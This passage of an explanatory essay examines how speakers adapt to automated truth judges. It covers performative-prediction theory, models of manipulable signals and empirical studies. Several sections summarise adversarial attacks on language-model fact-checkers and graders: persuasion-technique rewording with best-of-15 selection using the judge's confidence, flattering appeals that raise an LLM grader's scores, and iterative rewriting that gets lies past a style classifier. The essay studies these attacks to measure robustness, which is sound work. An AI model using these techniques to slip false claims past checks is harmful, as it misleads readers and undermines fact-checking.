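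Judges built on neural networks need not meet this condition. Strong convexity implies that exactly one choice of settings is best, but swapping two units in a network's hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the settings without changing the network's output. The best settings are therefore not unique, and γ cannot be above zero. The theory is even further from practice for prompted language models, since developers mostly edit the prompt or switch to a newer model.

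Retraining a neural network may still converge. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) proves that retraining approaches a stable classifier, or at least a small neighbourhood of one, under different conditions, which concern the model's predictions rather than its weights. Squared error, for instance, is strongly convex in the predictions even when it isn't in the weights. In the paper's simulations, people whose applications a model rejects swap some of their features for those of randomly chosen others. The paper suggests that people who edit a rejected social media post may behave similarly.

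The tradeoff is a stricter assumption about how people respond. It allows a new model to make existing kinds of input more or less common, but not to prompt inputs that had no chance of appearing before. That seems plausible for someone who edits a rejected post at random, but much less plausible for a campaign that searches for wording that a particular judge misclassifies, because nobody may have had a reason to use that wording before the judge was in use.

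### A stable judge can be the worst one

Retraining can converge to a stable point that is not close to an optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between stable and optimal points is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data. When speakers barely respond to the judge, ε is small and the two points nearly coincide.

When speakers respond more strongly, the bound can be too loose to be useful. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a case in which the only stable point has the highest performative risk of any model. In a simple version, the setting θ lies between −1 and 1, the data are the single number z = 0.75θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θz. Here β and γ are both 1 and ε is 0.75, so retraining is certain to converge.

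Suppose the designers start at θ = 1, the optimal setting, where the performative risk is −0.25. (This loss can be negative, and lower is better.) The data are then at 0.75, and the setting that fits them best is 0.75. Switching to that setting would lower the risk to about −0.28 if the data stayed put, but they move in response, and the actual risk is −0.14. The next retraining brings it to −0.08. Each update improves the fit to the latest data but makes the model worse in use, and the process ends at θ = 0, where the risk is 0, the worst possible value.

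This loss function wasn't designed to resemble fact-checking, so we can't use the example to estimate how often real judges get worse in this way. But it does show that a judge isn't necessarily good just because retraining no longer changes it. The paper's title refers to an analogy with online echo chambers, where people hear their own ideas repeated and can't tell whether they hold up elsewhere.

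Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic recommend that designers first estimate how the data change when the model changes, then choose the model that does best against that estimate. They show that, under some further assumptions, the performative risk is convex when ε is at most γ/2β, half the threshold for convergence, so designers can find the optimum by adjusting the model in small steps that lower the risk. To make the estimate for a truth judge, designers would have to deploy several versions and record how speakers changed their claims under each.

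### Limits on computation and data

If ε is too large for retraining to converge, there is probably no efficient general method for finding a stable point. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that once εβ/γ is even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable point is PPAD-complete. That makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which researchers know of no efficient method. The result holds even for squared error and data that shift linearly with the model's settings. In the worst case, any method that works by refitting the model to the data that result from its use needs exponentially many refits.

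Designers could try to get back below 1 by adding a penalty on extreme settings, which raises γ. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this can remove the meaningful equilibria. The penalty could make a truth judge easy to stabilize by pushing it toward giving every claim nearly the same score. These are worst-case results for models with many settings, and a judge with a single adjustable threshold is a far easier problem.

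A lack of data will probably limit retraining before a lack of computing power does. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no dataset that records how a real population responded to a series of different models. Most experiments take a fixed dataset, often of loan applicants, and add a formula for how people react. The survey considers repeated retraining feasible only when new samples are easy to obtain, as they are in a simulation. In real use, each round needs new labels, and a reliable way to produce those automatically would make the classifier unnecessary.

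Retraining the judge is a serious problem for fact-checking because professionals would have to check a new batch of claims after every update, and they often disagree with one another. A developer could save money by having a stronger language model label the claims. But if some wording leads both models to misjudge a claim, the new training data will contain the same error, and retraining on it will not remove the error.

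The theory also assumes that speakers settle on a response that depends only on the current judge. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe extensions in which the previous distribution of data matters too. These extensions probably suit speech better, because a campaign that learned a useful phrasing under last year's judge will still know it this year.

### Responding less than the data justify

Designers can also reduce how much depends on the verdict. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2021) study a designer who wants to match a reward to a hidden quality but observes only a measure that people can manipulate. They find that the designer should commit to responding to the data less strongly than it would justify once collected.

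In the case of a truth rating, the reward could be a post's reach. The paper reuses two of the letters from the convergence condition, so β and γ have new meanings from here on:

- η is what the judge is supposed to measure, the support that a speaker's claims would show if nobody gamed the score.
- γ is the speaker's skill at gaming.
- x is the apparent support that the judge observes.
- β is the strength of the response, so a speaker with apparent support x gets reach βx.

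Speakers game more when the response is stronger and when they are better at gaming. In the simplest version of the model, x = η + βγ. We express η and γ as deviations from their averages and assume that they are independent, each with a variance of 1.

The platform wants reach to equal η. It misses by

βx − η = β²γ − (1 − β)η,

and the average squared error is

Loss = (1 − β)² + β⁴.

The first term is the loss from ignoring real differences in quality, and the second is the loss from rewarding skill at gaming. The second term grows quickly because, when reach responds more strongly to the verdict, speakers have more reason to game the judge and their gaming has a larger effect on reach.

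| Response β | Real differences ignored | Gaming rewarded | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore the score) | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.59 (optimal) | 0.168 | 0.121 | 0.289 |
| 0.68 (stable) | 0.101 | 0.217 | 0.318 |
| 1 (naive) | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A naive designer sets β to 1 using data from before the score mattered, when x equaled η. Once speakers adapt, using the score is no better than ignoring it.

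Retraining improves on this considerably. If the current response is β, the best fit to the resulting data is 1/(1 + β²), so successive retrainings take the response from 1 to 0.5, 0.8, 0.61, 0.73 and eventually 0.68. The third retraining, at 0.61, is almost optimal, with a loss of 0.29. The designer cannot tell this from the data, which seem to justify a stronger response. The fourth retraining raises the response to 0.73 and the loss to 0.36.

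Frankel and Kartik explain why the optimum is below the stable point. At 0.68 the response fits the current data as well as possible, so reducing it slightly barely worsens the fit. The reduction also leads to less gaming, which makes x a better guide to η, and this benefit is not negligible. The designer should keep reducing the response until the loss of fit from a further reduction would equal the gain from less gaming.

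Lowering β from 0.68 to 0.59 in this example cuts the loss by only about 9 percent. The gain is larger if the best gamers have the weakest claims, which seems likely for speech because accurate speakers have less need to game. With a correlation of −0.5 between η and γ, Frankel and Kartik's formula gives a loss of 0.53 at the stable point and 0.43 at the optimum, a cut of about 19 percent. The optimal β is lower when the stakes are higher. If speakers game twice as much at every level of β, perhaps because an election is close, the optimum in the original example falls from 0.59 to 0.42.

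In this model, gaming causes losses only because speakers differ in their skill at it. If everyone inflated their apparent support by the same amount, the designer could subtract that amount. Cheap language models might therefore do less damage than expected if they make all speakers equally good at gaming. But subtraction can't separate strong claims from weak ones once both have reached the top of the scale.

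### What a lighter verdict gives up

A platform could lower β by showing a refuted post to somewhat fewer people instead of hiding it. The mayor of Norvale would then have less reason to spend an afternoon testing 20 versions of the 40 percent claim. But the mayor's incentive depends on everything there is to gain from a good verdict. If newspapers report every rating on their front pages, a small change in one platform's ranking will hardly affect that incentive.

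Giving the verdict less weight also gives the mayor less reason to tell the truth. In Frankel and Kartik's main model η is fixed, so a stronger response never makes anyone more accurate. They acknowledge that the result could reverse if the designer also wants to encourage better behaviour. Someone who would have corrected 40 percent to 12 to avoid losing most of a post's audience might not bother if they stood to lose only a tenth of it.

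Suppose that, in the example, each unit of β also brings about corrections worth v, measured on the same scale as the loss. The best response rises above the stable value of 0.68 only if v is more than about 0.64. At that level, the corrections would be worth about 0.43, more than the entire remaining loss of 0.32. So corrections have to be quite valuable before a platform should respond more strongly than retraining would lead it to. They may well be that valuable for false claims about how to vote or which medicines are safe, but this is harder to believe for exaggerated crime statistics. The best response is lower if the platform also cares about the effort that speakers waste on gaming.

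### Keeping the commitment

A platform that sets the weight of the verdict at 0.59 will soon have data that seem to support raising it to 0.74. A regression would show that the change cuts the loss from 0.289 to 0.258, and at first it would. Speakers would then adapt to the higher weight, and the loss would rise to 0.37. An automatic retraining system would make this mistake even if nobody decided to break the commitment to 0.59. To keep that commitment, the platform would have to exclude the weight from retraining.

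Speakers have more reason to game a score when several platforms use it. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows that higher stakes make people's actions reveal more about their gaming ability and less about how they would naturally act. Letting more observers see those actions can therefore leave the existing observers worse informed. In the worked example, if a second platform of equal size adopts the score and also responds at 0.59, speakers have twice as much to gain and game twice as much. The first platform's loss rises from 0.29 to 0.65 even though it has changed nothing. A developer that trains a model on the score similarly adds to the incentive to game it.

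Competition also weakens restraint when the total stakes stay the same. Only the platform that responds less suffers from the poorer fit, but every platform benefits from the reduced gaming. If equally large platforms split the original stakes, and each chooses its best response while taking the others' as given, the same arithmetic gives a response of 0.63 with two platforms and 0.66 with five. The response approaches the stable 0.68 as the number of platforms grows. Frankel and Kartik (2021) make the general point about banks and colleges, and suggest that a government could intervene to improve on the competitive outcome.

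*Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) offers a partial solution. In Ball's model, an intermediary, such as a credit-scoring company, observes several features of a person and publishes only one combined score. The intermediary can commit to a formula, while the reader does whatever seems best after seeing the score. Ball finds that the most accurate linear formula gives some features less weight than the data justify, to discourage gaming, and gives others more, so that the score is still right on average. A reader who sees only the score has no reason to adjust it. If the reader could also see the features, they would restore the missing weight, and people would game those features again.

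A truth judge might give less weight to the number of citations and more to agreement with independent records. Ball's formula underweights a feature more when people differ more in their ability to fake it. Surprisingly, it also underweights a feature more when its honest value is more informative, presumably because readers would otherwise rely on it so heavily that faking it would be especially rewarding. Accuracy is even higher if the reader can commit to a decision rule, and lowest if the reader sees every feature and can't commit to a rule.

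Limiting the weight of a signal will be harder with public speech than with credit. A lender can't easily see a borrower's full history without a credit bureau, but anyone can read a mayor's post and count its citations. A platform that wanted to give citations their full weight could calculate that part of the score itself.

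## How much accuracy is lost when false claims are reworded

The models in the last two sections assume how hard it is for speakers to adapt. Researchers have tested what adapting can achieve in practice by rewording claims that a judge rated correctly and running the judge again. They usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of those claims that the judge gets wrong after the rewording. This rate excludes claims that the judge got wrong in their original wording.

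Published rates range from about 3 percent to 90 percent. Much of the spread comes from differences in how many wordings the speaker can try and how strictly the researchers require the new wording to make the same false claim.

### One rewording or the best of 15

*LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* used a small language model to rewrite 14,055 claims from two benchmarks, FEVER and FEVEROUS, whose correct verdicts come from Wikipedia. FEVER claims are about eight words long. FEVEROUS claims are about three times as long, and some need evidence from tables. The model wrote 15 versions of every claim, each using a different persuasion technique, such as an appeal to authority, an attack on someone's reputation, a change of subject or vague wording.

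Three models trained for the task then judged the claims: RoBERTa, a small text classifier from 2019, and versions of Llama 3 and Mistral with seven or eight billion parameters. In the main tests, the researchers also gave the models the right evidence, so a failed search could not explain a wrong verdict.

| Judge | Benchmark | Accuracy on original claims | Random technique | Worst of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
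| RoBERTa | FEVER | 94.3% | 76.4% | 16.4% |
| RoBERTa | FEVEROUS | 89.4% | 72.6% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3 | FEVER | 90.3% | 76.1% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3 | FEVEROUS | 85.0% | 76.5% | 35.4% |
| Mistral | FEVER | 91.4% | 76.0% | 15.0% |
| Mistral | FEVEROUS | 88.6% | 76.5% | 21.6% |

Rewording claims with a randomly chosen technique lowered accuracy by 8.5 to 17.9 percentage points, while neutral paraphrases of the same claims lowered it by less than 4. When the version of each claim that most reduced accuracy was used, accuracy on FEVER fell to between 12.7 and 16.4 percent, far below the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

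A speaker who picks a technique at random doesn't need to know anything about the judge. The worst-of-15 figures assume a speaker who can submit all 15 versions, see the judge's confidence in each verdict, and keep the version that moves the judge furthest towards the wrong answer. Both columns use the same wordings, so the gap of 41 to 63 points between them is due to the speaker's ability to query the judge.

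These figures combine false claims accepted with true claims rejected, and only the first kind of error helps a dishonest speaker. When claims were reworded with a random persuasive technique, RoBERTa accepted only 7.0 percent of the false ones on FEVER and 3.9 percent on FEVEROUS. Most of the lost accuracy came from true claims, of which it rejected 39.2 and 44.9 percent, so a single random technique was more likely to hurt an honest speaker than to help a dishonest one. RoBERTa may have rejected so many true claims because persuasive wording often adds something that the evidence doesn't mention.

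In the worst-of-15 test, the researchers also chose the version of each true claim that the judge was most likely to reject, which no speaker would do to their own claim. For a speaker making a false claim, the relevant figure is the share of false claims with at least one version that the judge accepted. For RoBERTa, that share was 75.9 percent on FEVER and 43.4 percent on FEVEROUS.

We can estimate the effect on readers by assuming that half of all claims are true, RoBERTa starts out equally accurate on true and false claims, and honest speakers don't reword theirs. The table shows how many of the claims that pass would then be true.

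| What speakers of false claims do | FEVER | FEVEROUS |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them as they are | 94% | 89% |
| Reword once, at random | 88% | 86% |
| Keep the best of 15 versions | 55% | 64% |

Without a judge the figure would be 50 percent, so on FEVER a favourable verdict has become almost worthless.

The formula for repeated attempts from the first section comes fairly close to these results. If the 15 versions had equal and independent chances of passing, 66 percent of false claims on FEVER and 45 percent on FEVEROUS would have at least one passing version. The actual FEVER figure is probably higher because the techniques differed so much. Vague wording passed 38 percent of the time there, while attacks on reputation and changes of subject passed less than 5 percent.

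The judges' training on these benchmarks doesn't explain the losses. A version of Llama 3 with no such training fell from 89.3 percent accuracy on FEVER to 77.1 percent with a random technique and 15.3 percent with the worst of 15.

Outside these tests, a judge has to find its own evidence, and rewording makes that harder too. The researchers measured how much of the necessary evidence appeared in a search tool's first five results. When claims were reworded with a randomly chosen technique, a keyword search found 17 percentage points less of it on FEVER and 16 points less on FEVEROUS, while a search that compares meanings found 8 and 12 points less. With the worst version of each claim, neither tool found more than 9 percent of the evidence. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2021 experiment in which putting claims into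 conversational language cut the share of evidence that one tool found from 90 to 72.2 percent.

Vague wording also harmed searches the most, because it removes names and numbers that a search could match. Repeating words already in the claim often misled the judge but hardly affected the search. The persuasion study measured the two stages separately, so it doesn't show how much the losses add up in a complete system.

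### Whether the falsehood survives

A speaker who swaps an exact false figure for a vague one has arguably weakened the claim instead of rewording it. The persuasion study allowed this as long as the correct verdict stayed the same. If the mayor of Norvale changed "fallen by 40 percent" to "fallen by at least a quarter", the claim would still be false, because crime fell by 12 percent. The rewrite would count as valid even though it exaggerates the drop less.

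*AtomEval* (Cen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test. It splits the original claim into small units, each with a subject, a relation, an object and any details that affect whether it is true, such as dates and quantities. A language model then checks whether every unit still follows from the reworded claim, and fixed rules check some of the details. The new wording may add material but must not lose anything from the original. Changing "40 percent" to "at least a quarter" would fail because the original figure can't be recovered from the new wording.

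The validity-aware attack success rate counts only rewrites that change the verdict and pass this test. To compare it with the ordinary rate, Cen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Mistral reword 400 false FEVER claims in five ways, with one attempt of each kind and no feedback from the judges. The judges were a seven-billion-parameter version of Gemma and an older classifier, BERT. Each cell below gives the ordinary success rate, then the validity-aware one, in percent.

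| Kind of rewording | GPT-4.1 against Gemma | Mistral against Gemma | GPT-4.1 against BERT | Mistral against BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different vocabulary or a conversational style | 17.1 → 2.4 | 40.5 → 4.8 | 12.7 → 10.3 | 25.7 → 9.7 |
| More complex statements | 8.0 → 7.5 | 68.3 → 8.8 | 57.1 → 51.7 | 90.0 → 15.1 |
| Mixing in other facts | 16.5 → 8.3 | 37.1 → 4.3 | 31.1 → 13.3 | 58.6 → 14.2 |
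| Leaving out details | 41.1 → 2.1 | 78.4 → 0.3 | 25.1 → 1.5 | 49.8 → 0.0 |
| Adding unsupported details | 2.9 → 2.9 | 41.9 → 6.7 | 11.2 → 11.2 | 39.0 → 12.7 |

In the most extreme case, Mistral changed Gemma's verdict on 294 of 375 claims (78.40 percent) by leaving out details. Only one of those rewrites (0.27 percent of the 375 claims) still asserted the original falsehood. Nearly all the others were retreats, which dropped or weakened whatever made the claim false. When GPT-4.1 mixed in other facts, every invalid rewrite that changed Gemma's verdict had at least partly corrected the claim, moving it towards what the evidence supports. Gemma may have been right to change its verdict in many of these cases.

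Ordinary quality filters would have missed most of the successful rewrites. When GPT-4.1 reworded claims by leaving out details, its success rate against Gemma was 41.1 percent. Discarding the rewrites that a standard measure rated too dissimilar from the original would have lowered that rate only to 40.3 percent.

Cen and colleagues also took 40 rewrites that had fooled a judge but no longer contained the falsehood, and had GPT-4.1 restore it with as few changes as possible. All 40 then passed the validity test, but only 9 still fooled the judge. This is good evidence that most of the rewrites had fooled the judge because their meaning had changed. However, the validity test agreed with human annotators on only 87.5 percent of a sample of 400 rewrites, and the annotators rejected about a fifth of those it accepted, so the validity-aware rates may be somewhat too high.

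One effect remains large under the stricter test. When GPT-4.1 reworded false claims as more complex statements, 51.7 percent remained false and BERT failed to detect them. The same kind of rewording produced a figure of only 7.5 percent for Gemma, so a result for one judge may not hold for another.

The two studies' results are closer than their headline numbers when the rewriter gets one attempt without feedback and the fact-checking model has the right evidence. Under those conditions, persuasion techniques got 4 to 7 percent of false claims past RoBERTa, and the valid rewrites in *AtomEval* got 0.3 to 8.8 percent past Gemma.

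The best-of-15 result is harder to trust. In the manual check described earlier, only about 90 percent of the rewrites that used these 15 techniques kept the correct verdict, even under the looser definition. A typical claim would therefore have one or two invalid rewrites among its 15, and selecting whichever rewrite fools the judge favors the invalid ones. Rewrites that use vague wording, the most successful technique, would probably fail the stricter test most of the time.

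Even without vague wording, the pass rates of the other 14 techniques imply that nearly 60 percent of false claims in FEVER would have a version that passes, assuming the techniques are independent. Some of those versions would also fail the stricter test, but neither study shows how many.

### Newer judges and judges that search

The judges in these two studies are small by the standards of late 2026, and somewhat newer and larger ones seem to handle everyday rewriting well. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (Wu, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 open-weight models with 2 to 38 billion parameters on claims from scientific papers. Each claim appeared once with a table or figure that supports it and once with an altered version of that table or figure that refutes it, so the true and false cases had identical wording. A language model then edited the claims as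 a researcher might ask it to, for example by fixing the grammar or making them more convincing or more cautious.

Rewording changed accuracy significantly in only a few cases. Cautious wording made all 11 models more likely to accept false claims, by 2 to 9 percentage points, but this seldom changed the verdict because the models were usually close to certain already. The effect therefore matters mainly for borderline claims. Wording meant to sound more convincing tended to have the opposite effect, making six of the models significantly less likely to accept true claims.

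Some of the cautious versions also made slightly weaker claims than the originals, since "roughly 30 percent" is harder to refute than "30 percent". The shift remained when Wu and colleagues removed rewrites that hedged numbers or comparisons, although they acknowledge their filter could not catch every change in meaning. They did not search for wordings that would fool the models, and they leave open whether the results would hold if someone did.

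*DECEIVE-AFC* (Ou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that deliberately revising claims lowered the accuracy of three systems that search the web from 77.5 to 61.9 percent, from 66.1 to 51.1 percent, and from 78.7 to 53.7 percent. About half of the claims were true, so two of the systems ended up close to chance.

It is unclear how well these results would apply to a political campaign. Liu and colleagues found that most tests of altered claims use FEVER, and that researchers have no common set of judges, measures and limits on how much a rewrite may change a claim. A typical FEVER claim states one fact that a sentence or two from Wikipedia can confirm or refute. The mayor's speech combines several claims, including one about cause and effect, and the relevant records may be incomplete or hard to find.

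None of these studies used the strongest models of late 2026 as judges. Such models, with good search tools, would probably catch many of the rewrites that fooled RoBERTa or BERT. But speakers can use stronger models too. In every comparison in the *AtomEval* table, GPT-4.1's successful rewrites kept the original falsehood more often than Mistral's did. If that pattern continues, better rewriters will less often weaken or drop the false claim by accident, and more false claims will get past the judge.

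### Judges that rely on style

Rewording is much more effective against a judge that is given only the claim and no evidence. When false FEVER claims that RoBERTa had previously caught were reworded with a single random persuasion technique, it passed 31 percent of them without evidence and 7 percent with evidence.

In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to tell true personal stories from invented ones by style alone. They then asked people and a language model, Llama 3.3, to make lies look truthful and truths look deceptive. The people and the model each had up to ten attempts per statement and received the classifier's verdict and confidence after each one. After exclusions, 223 human results and 278 model results remained.

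| Measure | After human rewriting | After the model's rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Lies that passed as true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Truths that the classifier now called lies | 52.2% | 4.2% |
| Accuracy | 48% | 46% |
| AUC | 0.59 | 0.77 |

The classifier's AUC was 0.86 before anyone reworded claims to fool it. Rewording by people lowered the AUC more than rewording by the model did, but the model's versions got false claims past the classifier much more often.

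The two measures give different results because AUC depends only on how the classifier ranks statements, while a verdict depends on whether a statement's score is above a cutoff. Suppose the classifier gives two truths scores of 80 and 90 and two lies scores of 10 and 20, and passes anything above 50. If rewriting raises the truths to 90 and 95 and the lies to 70 and 80, both lies pass. The AUC is still a perfect 1, because every truth still scores higher than every lie. The language model's rewrites had a similar effect, making nearly every statement look more truthful, whatever the model was supposed to do. People's rewrites raised some scores and lowered others, which mixed up the ranking.

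A higher cutoff could therefore undo some of the damage done by the model, as it can in strategic classification. It couldn't undo all of it, because an AUC of 0.77 means that many lies now score higher than truths. The human AUC also partly reflects people trying to make their own true statements look false, which few real speakers have reason to do. The first row of the table matters most for someone who wants a lie to pass.

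The AUC fell by more than the starting figure of 0.86 suggests. That figure comes from the full set of test statements, but participants received only statements that the classifier had judged correctly with at least 80 percent confidence. The classifier therefore ranked those statements perfectly, so the AUC fell from 1. Some of that fall would probably have happened even if the rewriters had no skill, because statements chosen for extreme scores tend to score less extremely after any change.

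As a check, the researchers had the model paraphrase each statement once, without mentioning deception. This got 35.4 percent of lies past the classifier, compared with 53.8 percent on the first attempt when the model was trying to make them look truthful. Someone who asks a chatbot to tidy up a false account may therefore get it past a similar classifier.

A judge can come to rely on style even if its developers want it to assess truth, because many benchmarks contain stylistic clues to the right answer. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) examined TruthfulQA, a widely used test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, which pairs a true answer with a false one for each of 790 questions. A simple classifier given only six surface features of each answer, including its length and its use of negative and hedging words, identified the true answers with 68.9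 percent accuracy. In another benchmark, HaluEval QA, false answers averaged 11.2 words and true ones 2.3, and a classifier using the same six features had an AUC of 0.973.

Some of these clues are reasonable, since the correct response to a misconception is often "no". But they don't make an answer true, so they invite gaming. Namjoo and colleagues trained nine classifiers on TruthfulQA, using the internal representations of small language models. They then tested the classifiers on 131 new pairs in which the false answers had the style of true ones and vice versa. Five of the nine did worse than chance. The weakest scored 26.7 percent, compared with 63.4 percent on pairs with natural wording. When the researchers retrained the classifiers on 476 TruthfulQA pairs with most of the clues removed, eight of the nine did better on the reversed pairs.

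Flattering or authoritative wording can somewhat raise the grade a language model gives a faulty answer, even when everything needed to judge the answer is on the page. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, had 14 language models grade faulty solutions to maths problems from 0 to 5, with and without added sentences meant to influence the grader. The largest increase in a model's mean score was 8 percent, from 3.88 to 4.19, for GPT-3.5 Turbo on one set of problems. GPT-4o's scores rose by at most 4.2 percent. The largest increase was 5.4 percent for a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters and 3.4 percent for one with 14 billion, so larger models were not clearly more resistant.

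Not every appeal raised the average score, and appeals to pity did so in only 7 of 24 comparisons. The increases were also small compared with the graders' initial leniency, as GPT-3.5 Turbo gave these faulty solutions scores of about 4 out of 5 before any appeal was added. The increases matter most where a small change in score decides whether an answer passes, or where a developer trains a model on the score.

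### Companies that write for machine readers

In all of these experiments, researchers produced the rewording or asked for it. Company filings show what speakers do when money depends on how software processes their words. Investors increasingly use programs to process the annual and quarterly reports that American public companies must file. Automated downloads of these reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, according to *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023).

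In 2011, the finance researchers Loughran and McDonald published a list of words for measuring how negative a financial text sounds. The study uses this timing to test whether companies write for software. If they do, those with many machine readers should have cut back on the listed words after 2011 by more than those with few. Cao and colleagues found this pattern. Jiang explains in a summary of the work that companies also avoided words that algorithms treat as negative more than words that only dictionaries for human readers class as negative. Good news alone would not easily explain that difference, because it should make both kinds of word less common.

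The change went beyond written reports. Software that analyses speech also rated companies with many machine readers as sounding more positive and excited.

The software in this case measured tone, and the study did not count false statements. A company can replace a listed word with a milder one that is just as accurate, so we can't use the results to estimate how much accuracy a truth rating would lose. The results do show that speakers will adapt to a published rule over several years without querying any particular judge. A word list is especially easy to adapt to because anyone can check a draft against it.

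Companies also responded to incentives roughly as strategic classification predicts. Cao and colleagues found a stronger effect among companies that needed more outside financing, and so had more to gain from sounding positive, and among companies that faced less risk of being sued over what they wrote.

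## Vagueness, silence and misleading true statements

A speaker can reword a false claim and hope that the judge misses it, but weakening or dropping the claim is often safer. Many of the rewrites that Cen and colleagues examined weakened or dropped claims by accident, and a politician can do so on purpose. The judge makes no mistake in such cases, so testing its accuracy won't reveal the change.

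### What politicians did after a fact-check

Some of the best evidence on whether politicians retreat comes from Italy. Mattozzi, Nocito and Sobbrio (2026), in *Fact-Checking Politicians*, followed 55 mid-ranking members of parliament for 16 weeks in 2021, working with the fact-checking organisation Pagella Politica. In each of the ten middle weeks, they randomly drew one member who had made an incorrect statement the week before, and then one of that member's incorrect statements. Pagella Politica published its check of the statement on Monday and tagged the politician on Twitter. It checked nobody twice and nobody else in the sample during the study, so ten of the 55 politicians received a check.

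The researchers counted every statement from the 55 politicians that appeared in the main Italian news agencies' coverage. The table shows how much a check is estimated to change a politician's weekly output.

| Statements per week | Average before the check | Estimated change | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 0.67 | −0.38 | 0.15 |
| Correct | 1.07 | −0.04 | 0.29 |
| All checkable statements | 1.73 | −0.42 | 0.39 |
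| All statements | 52.17 | −6.53 | 3.36 |

The number of incorrect statements fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation, more than half the earlier average, and the effect lasted for up to eight weeks. The number of correct statements did not rise. The total number of statements fell by about a seventh of a standard deviation, and the share that nobody could check rose. Mattozzi and colleagues conclude that politicians replaced incorrect statements partly with silence and partly with vaguer language.

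Readers benefited somewhat from this. If we apply the estimated changes to the earlier averages, the share of checkable statements that were correct rises from 62 to about 78 percent.

The evidence for vaguer language is weaker than the evidence for fewer falsehoods. By the same arithmetic, the share of statements that are uncheckable rises only from 96.7 to 97.1 percent, while their number falls by about six a week, so these politicians mostly just said less. The chance that a politician made any checkable statement in a given week fell by 15 percentage points, from 63 percent, but this result is significant only at the 15 percent level, not the usual 5 percent.

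The study can't rule out corrections either. If the politicians had replaced every incorrect statement they stopped making with a corrected one, the weekly number of correct statements would have risen by 0.38. With a standard error of 0.29, the data are compatible with a rise of that size or with a fall.

Another difficulty is that the draw included only politicians who had just made an incorrect statement, and people tend to do better after an unusually bad week. The politicians who were eligible but not picked also improved, though by less than half as much. Compared with them alone, the ten who received a check made 0.27 fewer incorrect statements a week, which is probably the fairer estimate. Ten is a small group, and nine of them belonged to populist parties. Mattozzi and colleagues found the same pattern when they added a pilot study and an observational study. The combined data covered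 62,918 statements by 86 politicians, 20 of whom received a negative check.

Ignorance doesn't seem to explain the response, because politicians who had already received a negative check in the previous year reacted at least as strongly as the others. The researchers suspect that each further bad rating hurts a politician more than the last, perhaps because voters or party leaders lose patience. All 55 politicians knew that Pagella Politica might check them, so the study measures the effect of receiving a negative check, not of having fact-checkers at all. An automated judge that rated every statement would raise the risk of a negative check for everyone, and politicians might respond to that differently.

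In an earlier American experiment on the threat of fact-checking, *The Effect of Fact-checking on Elites*, Nyhan and Reifler (2014) randomly divided 1,169 state legislators in nine states into three groups before the November 2012 elections. The first group received letters warning that a bad PolitiFact rating could damage their reputations and chances of re-election. The second received letters that mentioned only a study of accuracy, and the third received nothing. The second and third groups did not differ significantly, so the main analysis combines them.

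| Outcome | Warned legislators | All others | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative PolitiFact rating | 1.0% | 1.8% | 0.125 |
| Accuracy questioned in the media | 0.3% | 1.0% | 0.042 |
| Either | 1.3% | 2.8% | 0.028 |

The warning had no significant effect on PolitiFact ratings, the outcome closest to what an automated judge produces. The other two results are significant only in a one-sided test, which checks only for a fall. A two-sided test would double the p-values to about 0.08 and 0.06. These results also rest on very few cases, with critics questioning the accuracy of 5 warned legislators and 22 others.

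Legislators who were sent warning letters received about as much press coverage as the rest and had about as many pages on their websites, so they don't seem to have spoken less. But they may have made fewer specific claims, a possibility Nyhan and Reifler acknowledge but couldn't test without coding what the legislators said. A legislator who replaced a false figure with a slogan would have counted as a success for the letters.

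### Why vague statements are believable

Speakers have a reason to be vague even when nobody checks them. Economists study this with models of cheap talk, in which sending a message doesn't itself reduce the speaker's payoff and the listener can't verify what it says. Crawford and Sobel published the standard model in 1982. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi et al., 2026) uses a version simple enough to work out by hand.

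Suppose the mayor of Norvale has a policing plan whose quality is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and only the mayor knows that value. Voters want to estimate it accurately, while the mayor wants their estimate to be too high by b = 0.12, the mayor's bias.

If voters believed exact figures, the mayor would add 0.12 to the true one. Voters who expected this would subtract 0.12, so the mayor would add more, and voters would subtract more. This never reaches a point where the mayor wants to report the exact figure honestly and voters can take it at face value.

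A speaker who would exaggerate an exact figure can still use two vague words truthfully. Suppose the mayor calls any plan below 0.26 "modest" and any better plan "strong". Voters who hear "modest" estimate 0.13, the middle of that range, and voters who hear "strong" estimate 0.63. A mayor with a plan worth 0.20 would like voters to believe 0.32. Saying "modest" makes their estimate 0.19 lower than the mayor wants, but saying "strong" would make it 0.31 higher, so the mayor says "modest". The cutoff is 0.26 because a mayor with a plan worth exactly that much wants an estimate of 0.38, halfway between the two. The mayor gains nothing from using the wrong word because it would shift voters' estimate too far.

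With more words, each range must be 4b wider than the one below it. The ranges must also fit between 0 and 1, so there can be at most N of them, where N is the largest whole number for which 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1.

| Speaker's bias b | Most ranges that listeners can believe |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 |
| 0.04 | 4 |
| 0.08 | 3 |
| 0.12 | 2 |
| 0.25 or more | 1, so the message carries no information |

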